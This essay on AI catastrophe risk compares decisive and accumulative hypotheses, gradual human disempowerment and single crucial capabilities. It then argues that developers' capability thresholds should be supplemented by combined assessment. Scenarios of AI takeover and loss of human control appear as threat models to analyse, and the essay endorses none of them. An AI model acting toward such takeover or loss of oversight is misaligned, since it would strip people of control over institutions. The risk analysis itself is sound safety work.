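Writers on AI catastrophes also disagree about whether to watch for one decisive event or many smaller ones. An *existential catastrophe* kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Most accounts of how AI might cause one involve a single overwhelming event, usually a superintelligent system taking control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the *decisive* hypothesis. She contrasts it with the *accumulative* hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions caused by AI could build up and weaken a society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

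The accumulative hypothesis takes the argument that many modest advances can add up and applies it to harms. It requires that many moderate harms be within reach, occur in the same period and make each other worse. Its conclusion is also harder to establish, because the damage has to be permanent.

### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with the "perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of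 the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth.

Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse during the blackouts. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Small faults in AI systems become serious under the strain and spread to healthcare and communications. Regional conflicts grow into wars while each government is occupied with its own crisis.

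The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A local disturbance spreads along the connections between the economy, politics and the armed forces. It grows where those connections form loops, as when citizens resist surveillance and their government responds with more of it. Each disruption also leaves the society less able to correct the next one, until a modest push can start a collapse.

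How much unrepaired AI problems raise the risk of collapse depends on how much rarer large shocks are than medium ones. Suppose a society can absorb any shock up to size 100 and has about a 0.1% chance each year of suffering a larger one. Each unrepaired AI problem lowers that limit by 10 points. If large shocks are much rarer than medium ones, every 10 points lost might double the yearly chance of collapse. If they are only somewhat rarer, losing 50 points might at most quadruple it.

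| Unrepaired problems | Chance of collapse within 20 years if large shocks are much rarer | Chance if they are only somewhat rarer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 15% | 4% |
| 5 | 47% | 8% |

In the first case, one problem raises the risk by about two percentage points, and five raise it by 45. In the second case, five raise it by only about six. These figures are illustrative and assume that nobody fixes any of the problems. If a new problem appeared every four years and people fixed each one within three, there would never be more than one at a time, and the risk would stay below 4% in both cases.

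The MISTER scenario illustrates the hypothesis rather poorly. An attack on the power grids of three continents is hardly a modest trigger, and might be catastrophic even for a healthy society. Engineered pathogens could also be disastrous by themselves, and the loss of 40% of jobs is not far below Karnofsky's jobs-based threshold for a transformation. A better test would combine only moderate harms, with an ordinary recession or storm as the trigger.

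Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but much weaker evidence that they cause permanent collapse, since most of those economies recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage, because it is realistic and gives regulators a reason to look for early warnings. That may justify monitoring, but it doesn't make the hypothesis more likely to be true. She doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie or what the warning signs would be.

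### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process that needs no triggering event. Its premise is that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and thought. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems took over most of these roles, institutions could keep running, perhaps very efficiently, while people lost the means to steer them.

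*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how this would happen. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, a flood of AI-generated content changes which ideas spread, possibly by exploiting human weaknesses. In politics, an AI-run bureaucracy governs effectively but without democratic participation.

Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. People without wages pay little tax and cannot threaten to strike, so the state has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. If most of what people read comes from AI systems, they may also find it harder to agree on what has gone wrong. A government that no longer needs its citizens can refuse to restore their place in the economy.

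The early losses might cause little alarm because the remaining safeguards would still stop most harmful policies, just as the railway mattered less in a country that had canals. Suppose that strikes, elections, courts and newspapers would each independently stop a harmful policy 70% of the time. With all four, 0.8% of such policies would get through. With three, 2.7% would, and with two, 9% would. With only one, 30% would get through, and with none, all of them would.

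In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that power was more likely to become concentrated among a few people than to leave human hands altogether. Shareholders already profit from companies whose workings they barely understand, and the reader saw no reason for them to lose that purchasing power. The reader also didn't see why politicians couldn't win elections by opposing a system that left voters starving. One of the paper's co-authors was sympathetic, but could still picture serious disempowerment without a sudden AI takeover. The objection counts against the claim that nobody would keep control, since the rich would have to lose power too, but everyone else would lose their influence in either case.

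Another objection is that if AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, people could ask them where events were heading and how to avoid a bad outcome. One reply in the same discussion is that people's wishes conflict. Someone who prefers not to question a comfortable belief may get an assistant that never challenges it, which leaves them worse off later. Companies and ministries will also run many of these systems, and an AI that does exactly what a ministry wants may not serve the public.

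### Resistance and repair

Jedlička argues that both accounts underestimate how strongly people would resist. He says they include feedback loops that worsen the risks but none that slow them down. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier protesters were. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

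The accounts include some resistance, but it fails. In Kasirzadeh's, it provokes more surveillance, and by Jedlička's own description, Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution. Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. Differences between countries are probably the stronger objection, because other countries could learn from one country's early mistakes in time to avoid repeating them.

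Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced. He argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause social upheaval before such AI exists. If he is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but the upheaval may not be any safer.

Another objection is that separate harms may stay separate. More online fraud does not obviously weaken a power grid, and two harms can overlap, as when deepfakes and propaganda destroy the same person's trust in the news. Chin (2025) partly answers this in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, using Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a complex, tightly connected system interact in ways that nobody foresaw, even though each part seems to work as intended. Chin's example is a supply chain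 so optimised that a minor disruption spreads through all of it.

Perrow's theory gives a reason to expect harms to accumulate where connections are tight, but not elsewhere. It also suggests loosening those connections as a remedy. For example, a hospital that keeps paper records and a backup generator is safer in a blackout, even if cyberattacks are no rarer.

### One ability that is enough

Sotala argues in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that an AI system could cause a catastrophe without being superhuman at everything. He defines a catastrophe as serious worldwide harm with ten million or more deaths. The system might need only a *crucial capability*, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare. He adds that even human-level intelligence can be enough, because a person authorised to use a nuclear arsenal could already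 start a world war.

This argument rests mainly on the idea that any one of the dangers would be enough on its own. A society fully protected against cyberattacks would still be exposed to an engineered disease, whereas in Kasirzadeh's account the same protection would make every other harm easier to survive. As with the ten thresholds, a common cause makes many dangerous abilities more likely to arrive together, but it also makes it less likely that at least one arrives.

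Sotala's account overlaps with the accumulative one. He notes that combinations of abilities could be as dangerous as superintelligence, and that one catastrophe could make a later one worse by weakening institutions. One of his scenarios is a gradual takeover, in which companies and governments hand over more and more functions to AI because doing so is profitable, until they depend on it.

He also points out that the level at which an ability becomes dangerous depends on the world's defences. If defences against disease are poor, less biological skill is enough to pose a major risk. A fixed safety threshold can therefore become too lenient without any change in the AI, for example if spending cuts weaken public health services. It can also become too strict if defences improve.

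### Lines drawn field by field

Developers' safety rules suit Sotala's kind of danger better than Kasirzadeh's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, each category has its own "High" and "Critical" thresholds, and crossing one triggers a response for that category. A model with High ability in biology or chemistry, for instance, requires tighter security, and protection against misuse if outsiders can use it. By the commentary's account, only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment, the pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. A model just below the cyber threshold would therefore not trigger them, however capable it was in the other two categories.

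The 2025 revision also made moderate abilities less visible. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium" risk and stopped specifically evaluating persuasion, where recent models had already reached "medium". Under the earlier system, a model that was moderately dangerous in several fields would have received several "medium" ratings.

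OpenAI counts an ability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. An ability that slowly erodes public trust might do severe and irreversible harm but still not count, because the harm is hard to measure. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with everyday AI use, where harm can develop through repeated conversations and decisions even though no single event clearly breaks a rule.

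OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet specific legal obligations, covers a wider range of dangers: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers. Chin finds the same four in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Of these documents, the Code also comes closest to having a rule about combinations. When developers choose which risks to assess, they consider, among other characteristics, whether a risk is "compounding or cascading". This could lead them to assess a combined danger, but it is weaker than a threshold that triggers safeguards.

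Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy also used thresholds, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It matched each level of ability with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which predates v3.0, let the company keep its ordinary safeguards for a model whose abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That wording took some account of abilities just short of a threshold, but it gave no method for combining several of them.

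Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since July. It makes written Risk Reports central and provides for external reviewers. A report gives its writers more room than a list of thresholds to discuss how several abilities interact. How much this helps will depend on whether the writers and reviewers address those interactions.

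OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows how a developer can apply a threshold and also weigh several dangers together. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in the unreleased model, so concern in a single field was enough to prompt a warning. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the possible cyber threshold, the break-in at Hugging Face, and the rapid progress of its own research as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. But it combined these kinds of evidence only after an incident, when it already could not rule out that the model had crossed one threshold.

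### Judging abilities together

The case for combined assessment is strongest when a harmful project requires several steps. Suppose a project has three steps and an unskilled person has a 10% chance of managing each, so the whole project succeeds 0.1% of the time. Suppose a safety rule applies when AI raises the success rate on any step to 90%. A system that does this for one step triggers the rule, although the project still succeeds only 0.9% of the time. A system that raises all three steps to 80% does not trigger the rule, but the project then succeeds 51% of the time, more than fifty times as often as with the first system.

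Separate thresholds make more sense for a skilled group that lacks one ability. If the group already manages two of the steps 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time, it succeeds in 8% of attempts. The system that masters one step could raise the group's success rate on the third step to 90%, and its overall success rate to 73%. Developers have to consider both kinds of user, so combined assessment would supplement the existing thresholds.

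The most obvious problem is the number of combinations. Ten abilities form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, and testers could not examine each one for every new model. Chin maps the steps by which a hazard could lead to harm, and testers could use such maps to narrow the list to the few combinations that complete a dangerous path. They could then test whether a model can carry out a safe imitation of the whole task, which would measure the abilities together without a formula for combining their scores.

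Vague triggers are harder to avoid. A rule that adds up scores is less precise than it looks, because testers could raise every model's total just by splitting cybersecurity into two categories. Leaving the decision to experts avoids this problem, but a company in a hurry could then accept almost any combination of moderate dangers, and its critics could object to almost any.

Because AI abilities tend to rise together, a combined rule might also apply to nearly every leading model. Frequent triggers could slow useful products, and staff could come to treat the warnings as routine. The benefit might also be short-lived, since the next model would probably cross one of the ordinary thresholds anyway. But a few months of warning could be valuable if safeguards took that long to build.

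Even a perfect combined test of one model would miss some accumulative harm, because the total depends on every company's products and on how people use them. Ten companies might each automate 4% of a country's jobs, and none of their safety reports would include the combined loss of 40%. Kasirzadeh therefore proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks across many banks. These bodies would also need triggers, but nobody has yet worked out how much unemployment or public distrust should count as a warning.
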